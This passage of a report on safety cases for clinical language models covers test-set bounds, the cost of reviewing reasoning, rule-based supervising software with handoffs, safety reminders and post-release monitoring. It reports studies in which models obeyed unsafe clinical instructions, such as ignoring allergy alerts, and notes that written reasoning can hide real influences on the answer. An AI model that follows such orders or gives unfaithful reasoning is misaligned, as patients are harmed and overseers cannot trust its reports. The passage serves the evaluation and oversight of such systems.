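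The cases must also be independent, and medical test sets often reuse their material. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) reports that no rule violations reached the user in 2,935 scenarios under one form of supervision. If the scenarios were independent, this would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate. But the researchers built them from 645 hospital encounters. If scenarios from the same encounter tend to fail together, the bound is closer to 1 in 215.

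Any change to the model invalidates the bound, because the test results come from a version that patients no longer use. Changes to the system around the model can matter as much. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports 94.1% accuracy and a 2.6% rate of high-risk errors when models received clean evidence with the question, compared with 76.0% and 9.6% with standard retrieval. When the model worked as an agent, accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed this increase in overconfidence.

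### The price of reviewing the reasoning

Participants in the MHRA's workshop on explainability asked how much effort people should spend checking a system's "reasoning" for flaws. The answer depends on how many errors the checking finds.

Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 of the app's answers along with the reasoning, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Most of these 200 errors, such as a wrong medicine in the summary for the nurse, would be less serious than a missed heart attack. The reviewer flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The second column of figures assumes that persuasive reasoning reduces the 70% to 40%. Each answer takes two minutes to read, and each flag takes another ten minutes to investigate.

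| | Reviewer flags 70% of errors | Reviewer flags 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 140 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 120 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 22% | 14% |
| Staff time for each error caught | 3.1 hours | 5.4 hours |

Even the better reviewer raises more than three false alarms for each error caught. Persuasive reasoning would probably reduce both false alarms and detection, because the reviewer would accept more answers, both right and wrong. If the reviewer flagged only 2% of right answers, false alarms would fall from 490 to 196. Staff would have less work and disagree with the software less often, and they might well conclude that the reasoning had improved review even though twice as many errors got through.

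The fall to 40% is hypothetical. Spitzer and colleagues found no clear sign of such a fall when radiologists read step-by-step reasoning. A hospital should use its own measured figures in the table.

### Where reasoning records belong in the argument

Reasoning records are most useful for finding hazards. A developer who reads a few hundred chains of thought from the chest-pain app might notice one that treats a normal heart tracing from last month as reassuring. That one example is enough reason to add the hazard to the log and write tests for it. At this stage it hardly matters whether the record reflects how the model reached its advice, because the tests will show whether old tracings change that advice.

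Reasoning records also help after an incident. If a patient dies after a model's advice to wait, its chain of thought may help investigators decide what to test first.

Cited facts are even simpler to check. If the reasoning includes a claim that a blood test was normal, software can compare the claim with the patient's record, and it can do this for every answer. A mismatch is a fault whether or not the claim affected the model's decision. This check cannot detect facts that the reasoning omits.

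The records are still not good evidence that a class of error will not happen. Suppose all 3,000 chains of thought include the sentence "I considered a heart attack." This would be weak evidence that the app never overlooks heart attacks, because the model could write the sentence as a stock phrase, and experiments on faithfulness have found that written reasoning can leave out influences on the answer. The test results support the claim about missed emergencies, and the 3,000 sentences add very little. In the diagram, the claim "the written reasoning reflects how the model decides" should have a hollow diamond beneath it.

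Developers could make reasoning records stronger evidence by measuring how many errors reviewers catch with them. If a hospital plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 140, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 63% to 76%. A cautious safety case would use the lower figure and assume that reviewers miss about 37% of errors. The hospital would also need the detection rate for reviewers who did not see the reasoning, to tell whether the records helped.

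A developer can also design the system so that the output depends on the recorded steps. In the chest-pain app, the model could fill in a form with fields for sweating, pain at rest and previous heart disease, and ordinary software could calculate the urgency from the form. The form would then be a true record of what determined the advice, much like the inputs to UpDoc's insulin rules. The model could still fill it in wrongly, but developers can measure how often that happens. However, the form has no place for a symptom its designers did not think of.

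### Rule-based supervision

Wu and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea. Each model had to fill in a "safety card" with its reply, giving the type of action it was taking, its confidence, any missing information and whether someone should escalate the case. Software then applied 15 fixed rules to the card and the reply. For example, if the card described a reply as general education but the reply contained a drug dose, the software flagged it. If the model had tried to use another patient's record, the software blocked the reply immediately. For most other faults, it returned instructions for fixing the reply and allowed the model two attempts.

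The study compared two ways of dealing with replies that still failed. With the handoff on, the user received a message to consult a healthcare provider instead. With it off, the researchers scored the original reply. These are the results for 200 synthetic scenarios with the configuration that the paper recommends:

| Model | Violations without supervision | Violations with handoff on | Violations with handoff off | Replies delivered with handoff on |
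|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With the handoff on, the models look almost equally safe, but nearly half of Qwen's replies never reached the user (last column). In a hospital, a clinician would have to handle each of those. A safety case that relies on a handoff therefore has to show that enough clinicians are available, including overnight.

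The violation rates are a poor guide to medical harm. Some violations were only formatting faults, and Qwen's most common one in these scenarios was a badly formed safety card. The low rates with the handoff on are partly a result of the study's design, because the software removes replies that break its rules before the study counts violations of those same rules. Even with zero violations in 200 scenarios, the researchers calculate an upper bound of 1.9% on the violation rate.

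Wu and colleagues had an emergency physician review 50 outputs from the larger test of 2,935 scenarios, without telling the physician what the software had decided. The physician rated 5 of 30 delivered replies as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed acute neurological problem and an inappropriate drug, and the software's rules did not cover clinical errors of this kind. With one reviewer and 30 replies, the true share of potentially harmful replies could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, but even 7% is well above a violation rate of zero.

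The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as harmful, though all of them lacked critical information. In the chest-pain app, the same message, "Please consult your healthcare provider", could result in under-triage, because a man having a heart attack may respond by booking an appointment instead of seeking emergency care. The app would need to treat a failed check as a possible emergency, and the hazard log should list the control as a new source of risk.

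### Safety reminders

Adding a sentence to the model's instructions is a much easier control to implement. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested this at Mount Sinai in New York. They gave 20 models cases in which someone asked for something unsafe, such as ignoring an allergy alert or cancelling a patient's follow-up tests to reduce workload. Some versions added pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The models chose between two harmful and two safe actions. In some runs, the instructions included a short reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

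Across about 10 million outputs, 16.6% of choices were harmful without the reminder and 10.1% with it. Without the reminder, the rate rose only from 14.3% with no added pressure to 16.0% when the request came as an order from a superior.

The reminder reduced harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented vignettes, and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases based on real discharge records. The overall figures are closer to the vignette results because there were five times as many vignettes as record-based cases. With equal numbers of each, the overall rates would have been about 29% without the reminder and 16% with it. A hospital should therefore give more weight to the results for the cases most like its own.

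*Communications Medicine* published the study online in September, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. When researchers repeated the same case ten times, the model's choice stayed in the same category throughout in only 80.4% of these groups of ten, so a single safe answer is weak evidence of safety. The 501 vignettes also came from only 50 templates. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept that does not estimate the risk from systems in use.

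*Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* found an effect of similar size, with critical safety concerns in 16.2% of ordinary responses and 8.9% of those that followed a safety-first prompt. Reminders are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but a safety case cannot rely on a control that still leaves 1 in 10 choices harmful.

In the chest-pain app, the equivalent danger is that a manager edits the instructions to discourage ambulance calls while the emergency department is full. A reminder might weaken the effect, but it would be safer to block any edit that doesn't have the clinical safety officer's approval and a new test.

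### Re-testing and monitoring

NSF says that under the new ISO guidance, manufacturers should define in advance what will trigger retraining, when they will return to an earlier version and how often they will check for a decline in performance. They should also track versions of the model, the training data and the test data. The guidance excludes language models, but these steps don't depend on the type of model, and a hospital could require them in a contract.

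A small update can break a safety mechanism without affecting a model's medical knowledge. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 1,920 safety examples, its violation rates without the supervising software rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three tests. The extra training had damaged the model's ability to write a valid safety card. Training on another 400 examples corrected the format and brought the rates below their original levels. The supervising software kept violations near zero throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the final violation rate could have missed the change.

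Running 3,000 stored emergencies through a new version of the chest-pain app would cost little, since most of the expense is in collecting the cases and agreeing on the right answers. But repeated use weakens the test. A version with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 cases without a miss. If a developer keeps adjusting the prompt and tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming that each version misses different cases. The hospital should keep some cases that the developer never sees, and replace them from time to time.

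Monitoring after release is slow to detect rare errors. If the app handles 200 emergencies a month and misses 1 in 1,000, it will miss about one every five months. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 200, there is still a 37% chance of no misses in the first month. The hospital will learn of a miss only if someone links the app's records to later admissions and deaths. The extra monitoring that FDA is considering in exchange for less evidence before sale would have the same problem.

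Near misses are more common than cases of harm and give earlier warning. Each time the model recommends waiting and a fixed rule changes this to "ambulance", the log records an error that the rule caught. The hospital can count these cases every week and read the model's reasoning in each one for clues to the cause. If the count doubles after an update, the hospital can restore the previous version before an error that the rules do not cover harms a patient.
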